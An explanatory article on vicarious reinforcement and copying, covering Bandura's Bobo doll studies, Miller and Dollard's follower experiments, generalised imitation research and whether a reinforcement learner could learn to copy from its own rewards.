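# Vicarious reinforcement and whether copying can be learned from one's own payoffs alone

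## What are vicarious reinforcement, copying and payoff maximisation?

Vicarious reinforcement is a change in someone's behaviour that comes from seeing another person rewarded or punished. One teacher described an everyday case in an assessment of *The Irie Classroom Toolbox*, a programme that trains teachers of young children to prevent violence. When the teacher praised some of the class by saying "what a lovely coloring you're doing", children who had not been working quietly overheard, came over and started to colour too. The psychologist Albert Bandura made this effect central to his social learning theory, an account of how people pick up behaviour by watching others.

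A child might do this because praise is pleasant and colouring evidently earns it. It is much less clear whether wanting praise is enough to make the child copy. The question is whether a learner that seeks only its own payoffs, and that neither evolution nor an engineer has built to copy, could come to copy others simply because its own experience rewards it for doing so. Answers tend to conflate three claims: that copying would increase the learner's payoffs, that the learner discovers this, and that it started with nothing that already favoured copying. Proving the first claim does not show that any learner would discover it, and a learner that does discover it may have started with a good deal that favoured copying.

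### Reward, reinforcement and the word "vicarious"

The observer is the individual who watches and may copy, and the model is the individual being watched. AI researchers often call the model an "expert" or "teacher" instead. A reward is an outcome that an individual values positively, and a punishment is one that the individual values negatively. Reinforcement is an increase in how likely an action is, caused by the reward that followed it. If a teacher praises a child for colouring and the child then colours more, the praise is the reward and the increase is the reinforcement.

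Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, defined vicarious reinforcement as a change in observers' behaviour that results from seeing what happened to someone else. It is vicarious positive reinforcement when they do more of what brought the model a reward, and vicarious punishment when they do less of what brought the model harm. He noted that the term describes the effect without explaining it. Children who overhear a teacher praise another child might learn what the teacher likes, become more hopeful of being praised themselves, or think more highly of the child who was praised. *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, a paper on preschool children, favours the second explanation, because children who see a teacher reward others may infer that the same act will bring them a similar reward.

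Cigales (1995), in *Vicarious Reinforcement is a Result of Earlier Learning*, objected to the name. In the behaviour-analytic tradition in which she worked, reinforcement acts on something the individual has done, but a child who overhears a classmate being praised has not acted or received anything. On her account, the praise is a cue that prompts the child to copy the act, because children have learned from their own earlier rewards that an act which earns praise for a classmate tends to earn it for them as well. In an experiment with 48 preschool children, she found that they did not imitate a model's rewarded choices when those rewards conflicted with what the children had experienced themselves. That fits her account well, though Bandura could reply that information which contradicts one's own experience is poor information. One can use the name for the effect without taking a side on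 its cause, but the cause matters because, if Cigales is right, vicarious reinforcement is itself a case of copying that children learned from their own payoffs.

### Kinds of copying

Copying is doing what another does because the other does it. The word covers several processes that require quite different abilities. Suppose a bird watches another bird lift a lever with its beak and get food. If the observer then lifts the lever with its own beak because it saw the other bird do so, it has imitated, which means it has copied the form of the action. If it has learned that a raised lever releases food and raises it with a foot, it has sought the same result by other means, which researchers call emulation. Or the activity at the lever may simply attract the observer, which then tries things until food appears. This is called stimulus enhancement when an object attracts the observer and local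 enhancement when a place does. In both cases, as *What's Special about Human Imitation?* notes, the observer then learns by chance or by trial and error.

In each case the bird ends up fed, so a researcher who wants to show imitation must rule out other explanations. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* lists three: the presence of another animal may speed up learning, the movement of an object may attract the observer to it, and the observer may learn how the device works regardless of who moved it. Suwandschieff, Wein and colleagues (2023), in *Two-action task, testing imitative social learning in kea (Nestor notabilis)*, use the ethologist W. H. Thorpe's definition of imitation as copying "a novel or otherwise improbable act". Cigales points out that later writers misread Thorpe as including only new acts, when a familiar act also counts if there was no other reason to expect it.

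Following someone to a place requires less than imitating their actions. In experiments that the psychologists Neal Miller and John Dollard published in 1941, a model always went to one of two boxes, and an observer who went to the same box got a reward. Observers learned to follow the model, and later followed new models in new situations. Bandura objected that the children had learned where to go but no new behaviour; a light above the correct box would have worked just as well. He was right that this is not imitation, but it is still copying, and the observers' own rewards clearly strengthened it.

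Cigales illustrates the same kind of copying with two people at a bus stop. Anne gets up and walks to the kerb. Julia has not seen the bus, or cannot tell that it is the one she wants, but she gets up too and catches it. This is a case of partial observability, because Julia cannot see everything that determines her reward, and Anne's behaviour gives her some of the missing information.

Social learning is a broader term that covers all learning that others influence, through what they do or what they leave behind. *Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) cites studies in which black rats learned to open pine cones if their mothers gave them access to cones at different stages of opening, while rats that met only whole cones never learned. The young rat ends up doing what its mother does, but it need not have copied her.

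### Learning from one's own rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring reward. In its simplest form the learner holds one number for each action, the action's value, which estimates how much reward to expect from it. After each try the learner corrects the estimate:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner got and what it expected. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap each update closes. Psychologists call the formula the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, uses it to explain how a cue that comes before food gains value. Lind and colleagues apply a version of it to the value of an action in response to something the learner sees.

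In this example, Julia is the learner and the action is "get up when Anne gets up". The action's value starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.2, and catching the bus gives a reward of 10.

1. On Monday she gets up and catches the bus. The value becomes 0 + 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2.
2. On Tuesday the same happens, and the value becomes 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6.
3. On Wednesday Anne was only stretching her legs. There is no bus and no reward, and the value falls to 3.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 3.6) = 2.88.

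To turn values into choices, Lind and colleagues use a common rule in which the chance of an action grows with the exponential of its value. If staying seated has a value of 0, then with their setting for how strongly values affect choice, Julia got up half the time at first and now gets up about 95% of the time.

So Julia has learned to copy by a rule that has no term for Anne or for Anne's rewards. Anne's getting up is just another stimulus, like the light above Miller and Dollard's box. If Julia only watched Anne get up and catch the bus, none of the values Julia has learned would change. Lind and colleagues accept this consequence for their simulated animals, which can change the value of a response only by performing it. Such a learner shows vicarious reinforcement only if, as Cigales proposed, its own past rewards have already taught it to treat another's reward as a cue.

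The learner described so far is model-free, meaning that it adjusts its actions directly from the rewards it receives. A model-based learner also learns to predict what leads to what, and uses those predictions to choose its actions. ("Model" here means the learner's picture of the world, not the person an observer watches.) Rigoli interprets most experiments on vicarious reinforcement as model-based learning. On this reading, the child already wants praise and learns by watching that colouring leads to it. She learns a new means of getting praise, but does not acquire a new goal. This seems the natural reading of the classroom case, though it requires the child to assume that what works for a classmate will work for her.

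### Maximising over a lifetime and over generations

Payoff maximisation is choosing, or learning to choose, so as to get the most reward for oneself, with no separate reward for resembling others. A reinforcement learning agent, as Barto describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts its policy, the rule by which it selects actions in each situation, to increase the reward it collects over time. What it tries to maximise is usually a discounted sum,

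$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the longer they take to arrive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 on the third step counts for 8.1.

Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, put artificial learners of this kind in the same space as an expert and rewarded them for completing the task, never for following the expert. They also argue that seeing the expert cannot lower the best total reward available to the learner, provided the expert does not interfere with the learner, because the learner can still use any policy that ignores the expert. Some policies that use the expert may do better. The argument covers only the best available policy, which the learner may not find by trial and error.

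Natural selection can also raise payoffs, measured in surviving offspring, over generations. Inherited tendencies that help their bearers reproduce become more common, without any individual having to learn anything. The simulation in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) combines selection with learning. Each agent inherits from its parent, with some mutation, a reward function that specifies what counts as rewarding and how much. It learns to collect as much of that reward as it can before it dies of age or hunger. Learning leaves the reward function fixed, so only selection changes it, across generations. Research on learning alone starts with a reward already in place, which makes it easy to forget the question Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) ask in their title, *Where Do Rewards Come From?*

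Copying can maximise payoff even if the individual that copies never learned that it does. Suppose that animals which copied their elders left more young, and that their descendants now copy from birth. Copying then maximises payoff in the evolutionary sense, but no living animal discovered its benefit. Similarly, a robot hasn't discovered the benefit of copying if its engineer noticed that copying improves its scores and wrote it into the program.

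### What may be built in

Something is built in if it is present before the learner's own rewards have shaped it. It is hard to tell from young children whether copying is built in. A preschooler who overhears a teacher's praise has already had years of rewards, so her readiness to copy could be inborn or learned from those rewards.

Every learner also starts with something. Lind and colleagues argue that ordinary associative learning, in which experience links sights and actions to their outcomes, can produce much of what animals learn socially, and they state explicitly that genetic predispositions guide this learning. Whether a learner copies "without being designed to copy" is therefore a matter of degree. A learner may start with the following, ordered roughly from least to most.

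1. Others are visible to it. In some of the experiments by Borsa and colleagues the learner receives a map with a separate layer for the expert's position, and nothing marks the expert as an agent. Even this is a small gift, since the learner need not pick the expert out from the walls.
2. It can match actions it sees to actions of its own. Watching someone eat is nothing like the sensation of eating, and getting from one to the other is known as the correspondence problem. The simulated animals of Lind and colleagues have no general solution and learn each match separately. Borsa and colleagues note that imitation in their setting requires a learner with the same actions as the expert, and with some record of at least two successive views of the expert, from which to work out what the expert did.
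3. Something pushes it to attend to others or to predict them. Evolution can make the sight of others stand out. An engineer can train an agent to forecast another's next move alongside its main task. Neither measure pays the learner for copying, but both bring useful information within reach.
4. It finds others' rewards, or resemblance itself, rewarding. Rigoli reports that very young children in every culture studied seek bonding and collaboration with adults, and describes a theory on which people imitate in order to win such social rewards. A child who copies to make a friend is still after a reward of her own. A learner that gets reward from resemblance as such is no longer a payoff maximiser in the sense defined above, even if it learns by exactly the same update rule.
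5. It has a rule to copy. Some psychologists propose a neural mechanism that disposes people to reproduce the movements they see. The counterpart in machine learning is behaviour cloning, which trains a learner directly to output the expert's actions.

The order is only rough, because the items do not build on one another. An animal might find company rewarding but be very bad at matching movements. Some cases also fall between items. Lind and colleagues simulate a young gull that has to approach a food truck and take a paper bag to get the chips inside. It learns much faster when other gulls are at the truck on a fifth of its encounters than when it is always alone. The simulation gives the bird an initial tendency to approach other gulls, and approaching a gull is not copying it. But when another gull is at the truck, this tendency leads the young bird to the same place as a rule to follow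 others would.

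## What did Bandura's experiments show about seeing someone else rewarded?

Bandura's best-known experiments used a Bobo doll, an inflatable figure that rocks back upright when someone hits it. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) found that nursery-school children who had watched an adult attack the doll later attacked it in the same ways. Nobody rewarded or punished the adult, so the study did not test how seeing someone else rewarded affects an observer.

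### The 1963 experiment

Two years later Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross did vary the outcome, in *Vicarious Reinforcement and Imitative Learning* (1963). They randomly assigned 40 boys and 40 girls, aged 38 to 63 months, from the Stanford University Nursery School to four groups. Two groups each watched one version of a five-minute television film in which one man behaves aggressively towards another in a playroom. In one version the aggressor ends up in control of the other man and the room, and in the other he behaves the same way but is severely punished. A third group saw the two men play vigorously with the same toys but without aggression, and the fourth saw no film.

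Each child then spent 20 minutes in a playroom. Some of the toys were suited to imitating the film (a baton, balls, Bobo dolls, a lasso, dart guns), and others, such as building blocks and a blackboard, were not. A hidden observer who did not know which film the child had seen counted two kinds of aggression. Matching acts were those in the film, such as lassoing the doll or shooting darts at plastic farm animals. Non-matching acts were aggressive acts that were not in the film, such as slapping the doll or crashing the toy cars. Counting them separately distinguished imitation from a general increase in aggression. A second observer also scored 11 of the 80 children, and the two sets of scores had correlations above 0.9.

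Children who had seen the aggressor win imitated him more than children who had seen him punished. Many children, especially girls, had low imitation scores, so the researchers compared the groups with a test that uses only the rank order of the scores. This kind of test can show that the aggressor's outcome affected imitation, but not how large the effect was.

The experiment could not show whether seeing the man win encouraged imitation or seeing him punished discouraged it. That would have required a group of children who saw the same aggression with no outcome, but neither control group had seen any aggression. It was also unclear whether the children who saw the man punished had failed to learn his behaviour or had learned it but not performed it. Bandura and his co-authors called for further experiments to separate what children learn from what they do.

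### The 1965 experiment

Bandura published such an experiment in 1965 as *Influence of Models' Reinforcement Contingencies on the Acquisition of Imitative Responses*. Each of 66 children, half of them girls, watched a model attack a Bobo doll in one of three versions that differed only in their ending. In one, a second adult gave the model sweets and praise ("You're a strong champion!", in the wording of an online textbook from Texas Wesleyan University). In another, the second adult scolded and hit him. In the third, nothing happened to him, which provided the comparison missing in 1963.

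In the first of two tests, each child spent ten minutes without instructions in a room like the one in the film. Children who had seen the model punished imitated him much less than the others did, and the drop was largest among girls. In the second, the experimenter offered each child treats, such as juice and stickers, for showing what the model had done. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, virtually all the children then reproduced the acts, whichever ending they had seen.

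The children who had seen the model punished must have known the acts during the first test and held back, because an offer of stickers cannot teach a child something she did not take in from the film. Bandura concluded that observed rewards and punishments affect performance, meaning whether people do what they have learned, much more than they affect learning. The Macmillan textbook compares this to the latent learning that the psychologist Edward Tolman found in rats. Rats that wander through a maze without food learn its layout, but show that they know it only once food is provided.

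The evidence for equal learning is a little weaker than it looks. The acts were few and vivid, and when nearly every child can reproduce them, a test will miss small differences in how well the children learned. The reward or punishment also came after the attack, when the children had already seen every blow, so it could not have affected how closely they watched. In his 1971 account, Bandura allowed that observers who know beforehand that a model's behaviour is rewarded may watch it more closely and rehearse it more. He expected this to matter most where people can choose whom to watch. In a 1966 experiment by Bandura, Joan Grusec and Frances Menlove, children watched a television in a darkened room. Those who knew in advance that correct imitation would earn a reward learned no more than the rest, presumably because there was nothing else to look at.

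In the first test, the children who saw no consequences imitated about as much as those who saw the model rewarded. So the experiment demonstrated vicarious punishment, and the sweets and praise added little or nothing. Bandura argued that people expect punishment for behaviour that others usually disapprove of, and that when none comes they take it as permission, which frees them to act as much as a reward would. That is plausible for hitting things, which small children expect adults to stop. It also means that evidence for vicarious positive reinforcement has to come from acts that nobody minds. Bandura wrote that in numerous experiments, seeing such acts rewarded generally increased them more than seeing them have no consequences.

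Other experiments with children also found that seeing punishment has an effect. Rosekrans and Hartup reported in 1967 that children were most aggressive after seeing aggression consistently rewarded and hardly imitated it after seeing it consistently punished. Children who saw it sometimes rewarded and sometimes punished were moderately aggressive. The punishment can also come from the model herself. In a 1968 study by Porro, children watched a filmed model break a rule. When the model approved of her own conduct, 80 per cent of the children later handled toys that they had been told not to touch, compared with 20 per cent when she criticised herself.

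### Four processes between seeing and doing

If children can learn an act without performing it and without any reward, something other than reward must explain the learning. In 1971, Bandura proposed that observational learning depends on four processes and a failure in any of them is enough to prevent imitation.

The first is attention. An observer can see a model without noticing the features that matter. People attend more to models who get results or whom they find attractive. They also see some people far more often than others. As Bandura pointed out, members of a delinquent gang have more opportunity to learn aggression than members of a Quaker group.

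The next requirement is retention, because an observer who acts after the model has gone must rely on memory. Bandura thought that people store what they see both as images and as words. Someone who has watched a model find the way through a maze can store the route compactly as RLRRL, a string of right and left turns, and will recall it more accurately than from a mental picture. In experiments with children and adults, observers who put what they saw into words or vivid images learned and retained it better than those who simply watched or were thinking about something else. Mentally rehearsing the actions also helps, which is useful when the observer lacks the equipment or permission to practise.

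The observer then has to turn the memory into movement, which Bandura called motor reproduction. A child may know how to drive a car and still be too short to work the controls. A golfer cannot see his own swing and must correct it by feel or from what onlookers tell him. Bandura held that an observer who already has the component skills can easily combine them into a new pattern. This assumes that observers can use the memory of someone else's movement to guide their own, and explaining how they do so is called the correspondence problem.

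Motivation comes last. An observer may have attended to an act, remembered it and acquired the skill to perform it, but still not do it because it seems likely to bring trouble. Bandura attributed the difference between the groups in the first test of 1965 to motivation, and the stickers in the second test removed that difference.

Reward can help learning by directing attention and encouraging rehearsal, but learning does not require it. Bandura's opponents, including Miller and Dollard, held that reward strengthens an imitation the observer has already performed. *Vicarious Learning Revisited* (1997), a behaviour-analytic paper, lists three findings that social learning theorists used against this view: observers imitate without being rewarded for it, they do so after long delays, and they imitate rewarded behaviour more than unrewarded or punished behaviour.

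### What an observed reward does

Bandura thought observed rewards had several functions, the main one being to tell observers which acts are likely to meet with approval and where. Behaviour that is welcome in a nightclub, for example, may cause offence in a church. On tasks that require people to grasp a concept, observers generally learn faster than the people whose rewards they observe. Bandura's explanation was that observers can give their whole attention to finding the solution, while performers also have to choose and carry out their responses and cope with the excitement of success and failure. He still put information first in his 1977 book, also called *Social Learning Theory*. TECFA's *Social Learning Theory (A. Bandura)*, an online summary, quotes his view that "from observing others one forms an idea of how new behaviors are performed".

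Knowing what earns a reward does not make anyone want to do it. So Bandura added a motivational function, in which seeing others rewarded leads observers to expect the same for themselves. He illustrated it with a 1965 experiment by Bruning, in which all the children got equivalent information about what to do, but some saw a performer receive large rewards and others saw small ones. Any effect of the observed reward's size on effort therefore had to come from something other than information about the right response. Surprisingly, children who had seen large rewards worked faster when they received smaller ones, and children who had seen small rewards worked more slowly for larger ones. Bruning suggested that frustration energised the first group and that the second was getting more than enough reward. The result shows that children compare their own rewards with other people's, but it is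 much less clear that it shows expecting a similar reward makes them try harder.

Observed outcomes can also affect behavior through emotion. In a 1967 experiment by Crooks, monkeys heard recorded cries of distress whenever another monkey touched a certain object. When the other monkey touched a second object, they heard the same recording played backwards, which did not sound like pain. The observers later played freely with the second object and avoided the first. Fear of the first object was enough to make them avoid it, without their having to work out what anyone approved of.

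Rewards and punishments also affect how observers regard the people involved. Bandura inferred, partly from the 1963 study, that praise raises a model's standing and punishment usually lowers it. But people who accept punishment for defending their rights may gain admirers. A punishment that looks unjust can also lead observers to misbehave more and turn them against whoever imposed it.

The last function bears most directly on learning from one's own payoffs. In a study by Ditrichs, Simon and Greene (1967), children watched models receive social approval for hostile responses. Some of the models became more and more hostile, while others became less so or responded at random. Later, the children received approval every time they gave a hostile response themselves, but only those who had watched a model become more hostile did so too. What the children had seen changed how much their own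 rewards affected them, which would not happen if they adjusted the value of their actions solely from their own rewards.

Bandura thought it highly improbable that seeing someone else rewarded strengthens the observer's response in the way the observer's own reward would.

If seeing someone punished can either deter or provoke observers, and seeing someone generously rewarded can either encourage or frustrate them, the theory can fit almost any outcome after the fact. It can be tested only if someone specifies in advance which function will dominate, and the 1971 account gives little guidance on this beyond the statement that it depends on the circumstances.

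### Objections to the experiments

People buy Bobo dolls to knock them over, and a child who hits one hurts nobody. Simply Psychology's *Bandura’s Bobo Doll Experiment on Social Learning* describes criticisms of the artificial setting, in which children watched adults they did not know. Novelty may also have inflated the results, since a 1990 finding was that children who had never met a Bobo doll were up to five times as likely to imitate the aggression as children who had. These are good reasons not to predict real-world violence from the experiments. They weaken the comparison between film endings less, because all the groups met the same doll. Its novelty could raise imitation in every group, but it doesn't explain why children who saw a punishment imitated less than the rest. The novelty effect also fits Bandura's emphasis on information, since a child who has never seen such a doll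 has more to learn from watching someone use it.

A second worry is that the children were only doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. A child who is shown a film of someone hitting a doll and then taken to a room with the same doll might conclude that she is supposed to hit it. As precautions, the researchers in 1963 kept the scorer out of sight, and the adult in the room did not interact with the child. Still, Lech's 1986 dissertation on vicarious reinforcement treats the examiner's presence and the observer's instructions or expectations as methodological issues.

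Bandura can partly answer this objection, because in his theory observed rewards work largely by letting observers learn what other people approve of. A child who infers from the film that these adults like to see the doll hit, and hits it for that reason, is doing what the theory predicts. The objection still threatens any claim that the effect would persist with nobody around to please. It doesn't apply to the second test in the 1965 study, where the experimenter openly asked the children to imitate in order to find out what they knew.

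The effect is also unreliable. Mark Thelen and David Rennie reviewed the experiments on vicarious reinforcement and imitation in 1972 and found mixed results. In *Vicarious Reinforcement Procedures* (2013), Gureghian still reported that the degree of vicarious responding varied between studies, and that problem behaviour was a possible side effect. If observed rewards work as information, we should expect some variation, because they would help only observers who lacked that information. The preschoolers in Cigales's experiment fit this pattern, since they ignored a model's rewarded choices when their own experience contradicted them.

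A classroom study by Alan Kazdin, published in 1973, is harder to reconcile with the idea that children learn *which* act earns praise. When a teacher praised certain pupils for paying attention, the children next to them paid more attention too. But when the teacher praised the same pupils for *not* paying attention, their neighbours again paid more attention. If the neighbours had taken the praise as information about the act that preceded it, they should have become less attentive. Kazdin concluded that the praise served as a cue. Perhaps these children had nearly always heard praise given for good behaviour, so hearing it was enough to make them behave. Cigales later gave a similar explanation for vicarious reinforcement in general. Copying is unlikely to explain the second result, since the neighbours did the opposite of what the praised pupils had done.

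In Lech's (1986) *The Role of Vicarious Reinforcement for Modeled or Alternate Behavior*, observers watched a model earn tokens by working a lever. Only some of the observers then used the model's lever, and they soon stopped. Lech concluded that such imitation is short-lived and depends heavily on the observer's past rewards, which he took to show the limits of social learning theory.

The update rule for learning from one's own rewards shows why such an effect might fade. Suppose seeing a model receive a reward of 10 leads an observer to expect the same before she first tries the action herself. If she then gets nothing each time she tries it, with a learning rate of 0.2 her expectation falls to 8 after one try, 6.4 after two, and about 3.3 after five.

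An unrewarded observer can end up less willing to work than she was before she saw someone else rewarded. This arithmetic predicts that she will lose interest, but not that her willingness will fall below where it started. Lee Sechrest reported in 1963 that children's effort could fall when a partner received praise and they did not. Thomas Ollendick and colleagues followed the effect over time in a study published in 1983. Same-sex pairs of children worked on puzzles in three sessions, two or three days apart. One child in each pair received constant praise and the other received none. The unpraised children did better at first, as vicarious reinforcement would predict, but their performance declined over the sessions. Researchers call this implicit punishment because going without what someone else is getting can act like a penalty.

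A single-session experiment could therefore find vicarious reinforcement where a longer one would find the opposite effect. This limits the conclusions we can draw from the 1963 and 1965 doll studies, which tested children for about 20 minutes after one film.

Bandura wrote in 1971 that seeing others rewarded was unlikely by itself to have much "sustaining power", and remarked that no one would advise an employer to keep staff productive by letting them watch a few colleagues collect their pay. He also argued that observers judge their own rewards against other people's, so a compliment may discourage someone who has just heard a rival praised more warmly. This explains the unpraised children's decline, but it is harder to reconcile with Bruning's finding that children worked faster when they got less than they had seen someone else get. One difference is that Bruning's children did get something,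 while the unpraised children in the puzzle study got nothing. Together, the results suggest that seeing someone else rewarded can get a person to try something, but that whether she keeps doing it depends mostly on the rewards she then receives.

### Where the use of others' outcomes comes from

The observers in all these experiments already treated other people's outcomes as relevant to themselves. Children might easily have assumed that an adult's outcomes didn't apply to them, since adults are allowed to do many things that children are not. Bandura's theory describes how observers use the outcomes they see, but not how they came to use them at all.

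In their 1961 paper, Bandura and colleagues assumed that children had acquired habits of imitation through earlier rewards and would carry them over to an unfamiliar adult in a laboratory. By 1971 Bandura was less interested in where imitation comes from. Some reinforcement theorists were studying what produces a child's first imitations, hoping to explain the later ones, but Bandura doubted that the two have the same causes. He argued that an infant who copies a gesture has the model in front of her to guide her, while an older child who copies something days later has to work from memory. This is a fair reason to study memory, but it does not explain why either child copies in the first place.

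The experiments could not show whether children's use of others' outcomes is inborn or learned from their own earlier rewards. The children in the 1963 study were on average four years and three months old, which is old enough to have learned it, and they would have behaved the same way in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to control, or at least know, the observers' earlier rewards.

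## Can rewards for copying create a general tendency to copy?

Neal Miller and John Dollard used rats in *Social Learning and Imitation* (1941) because an observer's earlier rewards are easier to know when it has had few relevant ones. A rat was more likely than a child to arrive without any habit of imitating, and its hunger was easier to control. Most earlier theorists had treated imitation as largely instinctive. According to Cigales, Miller and Dollard were the first to propose that individuals learn to imitate, and continue imitating, because it brings them rewards.

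### Following a leader for food

On Miller and Dollard's theory, all learning needs a drive, a cue, a response and a reward. If a hungry rat responds to something it sees and then finds food, it becomes more likely to respond the same way when it sees that thing again. Copying fits this scheme if the cue is another animal's behaviour. Miller and Dollard called the simplest case matched-dependent behaviour. The follower cannot see or recognise whatever guides the leader, so it uses the leader as its cue, and it gets a reward when its response matches the leader's. Julia did this at the bus stop. The follower need not be aware that it is matching anyone.

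*Imitation as a Function of Drive, Reinforcement, and Stimulus Ambiguity* (Larson, 1967) describes Miller and Dollard's first test. The leaders were albino rats that had learned to run to a black card, which the experimenters placed at random at the end of the left or right arm of a raised T-shaped maze. Each hungry follower started on the stem of the T, behind a leader. Some followers got a reward for taking the same arm as the leader, and a control group got one for taking the other arm. Training lasted 14 days, with seven trials a day. The followers might have learned to look for the card themselves, so Miller and Dollard removed the cards on the last two days. The two groups still differed sharply in how often they went the leader's way.

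The rats began with no marked tendency to imitate or to avoid imitating, and they learned to go the same way as the leader or the opposite way, whichever was rewarded. The leader's turn served as a signal of where the food was, so the result doesn't require a built-in preference for matching.

In further experiments Miller and Dollard changed the colour of the leaders, the followers' drive and the surroundings, and concluded that rats carry the habit of following into new situations. But Richard Solomon and M. R. Coles reported in 1954 that although 97 per cent of their rats learned to follow a leader to food in a T-maze, the habit did not carry over to a different drive and a different situation. Galef, Mischinger and Malenfant, in *Hungry rats' following of conspecifics to food depends on the diets eaten*, found that rats trained to follow in a maze were more likely to follow a leader that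 had eaten a food the followers knew to be safe than one that had eaten a food they knew to be poisonous.

Besides the two-box experiments with children, Miller and Dollard trained children to discriminate between leaders and tested whether a leader's prestige, or lack of it, spread to new leaders and other kinds of response.

In the 1950s, Schein and Schwartz found adults harder to train, with less matching than Miller and Dollard had found among children and rats. Kanareff and Lanzetta suspected that adults saw the experiment as a test, in which one is not supposed to copy. They asked people to make 75 judgements of pitch. In 60 of these the tones were identical, so listening harder could not help. The experimenters treated the model's answer as correct on 80, 50 or 20 per cent of trials, depending on the group. There were only two possible answers, so someone who always copied a model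 who was right 80 per cent of the time would also be right 80 per cent of the time, and someone who always gave the other answer would be right 20 per cent of the time. A learner that cared only about being right should therefore copy more as the model's success rate goes up. People did this only when their instructions had suggested that copying was acceptable, so they evidently cared about something besides being right. In Larson's own experiment, participants did learn to imitate when it was rewarded, but more weakly than in earlier studies. She thought this might be because she had not stressed that imitation was welcome.

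### Rewarding the form of an action

Miller and Dollard knew that a follower in a maze copies a choice and not a movement, and they put matched-dependent behaviour at one end of a continuum. They reserved the word "copying" for the other end, where the learner compares its own act with the model's and corrects the difference. Cigales gives the example of a language student who repeats a phrase after a recording and listens for how close the two sound. The student has to perceive sameness and difference, which the rat in the maze does not need to do.

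In the 1960s, behaviour analysts tested whether reward could produce this more demanding kind of imitation. In a 1964 study by Donald Baer and James Sherman, an experimenter used a talking puppet to praise young children for copying its nods, mouth movements and nonsense phrases. The puppet also pressed a bar, but copying this never earned praise. Some children still pressed their own bar more often as praise for the other three acts continued. When the experimenter stopped praising those acts, bar-pressing declined, and it recovered when the praise resumed.

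These children could already imitate, so the study showed only that reward can increase or decrease imitation. In 1967, Baer, Robert Peterson and Sherman trained three children with severe intellectual disabilities who did not imitate at all. The trainer demonstrated an act, such as standing up, nodding or opening a door, physically guided the child through it, and gave the child food. Over many trials the trainer gave less and less help, until the child copied the demonstration without any. The trainer also mixed in other acts that never earned food when copied, and the children came to copy those as well. The trainers then gave food after the child had gone for some time without imitating, and both kinds of imitation declined. When food again depended on imitating, both returned.

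The change of rule was a clever control because the children still got food from the same person in the same room. The drop must therefore have come from the broken link between imitating and eating, rather than from hunger or disappointment with the trainer. Sherman, Clark and Kelly, in *Imitative behavior of preschool children*, give the name that researchers adopted for such results, "generalised imitation". It means that after some imitations are rewarded in training, others that nobody has rewarded appear and persist.

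Thomas Brigham and James Sherman found in 1968 that the effect extends to how accurately children imitate. A model said English words to three preschool children and rewarded accurate imitation. The model also said Russian words, which were new to the children, but never rewarded imitations of them. The children's Russian became more accurate while the model rewarded accurate English. When rewards no longer depended on imitating the English words, accuracy in both languages declined.

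The effect also appears in ten-month-old infants. Cigales describes a 1988 experiment by Poulson and Kymissis in which mothers demonstrated 15 actions, each with a different toy, to their infants. The mothers praised imitation of ten of the actions but not of the other five. Imitation of all 15 increased together.

The habit of copying does not always spread to new kinds of act. Garcia and colleagues (1971), in *The development of generalized imitation within topographically determined boundaries*, trained four children with intellectual disabilities, none of whom could imitate on request. Training in one kind of act, such as body movements, led the children to imitate new acts of that kind but not of other kinds, such as speech. The trainers had to start again for each kind of act, so the tendency the children learned was not fully general.

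### Gewirtz and Stingle's argument

Jacob Gewirtz and Karen Stingle argued in 1968 that the same process explains imitation in general. A child first imitates by chance, or because an adult guides her through the act or rewards closer and closer approximations. If someone rewards the imitation, she repeats it. After this has happened with several different acts, she treats them as one class because they all have the same consequence. A new act joins the class if it is similar enough to the existing members. After that, occasional rewards for some imitations are enough to maintain the whole class.

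In what Freud called identification, a child takes on a parent's values, manner and role as well as particular acts. Gewirtz and Stingle thought this was only generalised imitation of one model across many kinds of behaviour. Some psychologists instead explained it by supposing that children find it rewarding in itself to be like someone they admire. If Gewirtz and Stingle were right, a child could learn to be like her parents because resembling them tends to be rewarded, without any inborn wish to resemble them.

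Miller and Dollard had proposed something similar, but they thought that repeated reward created a *drive* to imitate. Behaviour analysts dropped the drive because they could describe the same facts without it. The difference matters for payoff maximisation. A child with a drive to imitate gets some satisfaction from the resemblance itself, so she might go on copying after all other rewards have stopped, whereas a child who has only learned that imitation is usually rewarded should eventually give it up.

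In one experiment, researchers rewarded some children and not others for imitating, then showed all of them a man behaving aggressively. The rewarded children were more aggressive afterwards, as Gewirtz and Stingle would predict. But they were also more aggressive in ways the man had not shown, so the rewards may have made them generally livelier or less inhibited. When the researchers offered an incentive for copying the man, the difference between the groups shrank and was no longer significant. A history of reward for imitating, like the endings of Bandura's 1965 film, seems to affect what children do more than what they learn.

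### Bandura's objections

Bandura thought that accounts of this type could not explain how a child first copies a new act. As UTEP's *Albert Bandura* explains, Miller and Dollard required the observer to perform the act and receive a reward for it. A reward can lead a child to repeat an act she already knows how to match, but she cannot be rewarded for matching an act she has never performed. Bandura did not think trial and error could explain the first match either. He doubted that anyone could turn random babbling into grammatical speech by rewarding the right noises, and pointed out that someone who learns to swim or drive by trial and error may not survive the errors.

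Gewirtz and Stingle's classes partly answer this. A child who has learned to match forty gestures may match the forty-first when she first sees it, as the children in the 1967 study did. Cigales also questions whether the acts in Bandura's experiments were new. In their 1966 film experiment, Bandura, Grusec and Menlove described the model's sequence of acts as novel, but they tested the acts one at a time, with prompts, and six- to eight-year-olds could probably already do most of them. Even so, the children reproduced between 6 and 17.5 per cent of the acts, depending on the group. Cigales concedes, however, that cue, response and reward cannot by themselves explain how anyone acquires a new response, and she explains it with other processes, such as shaping and generalisation.

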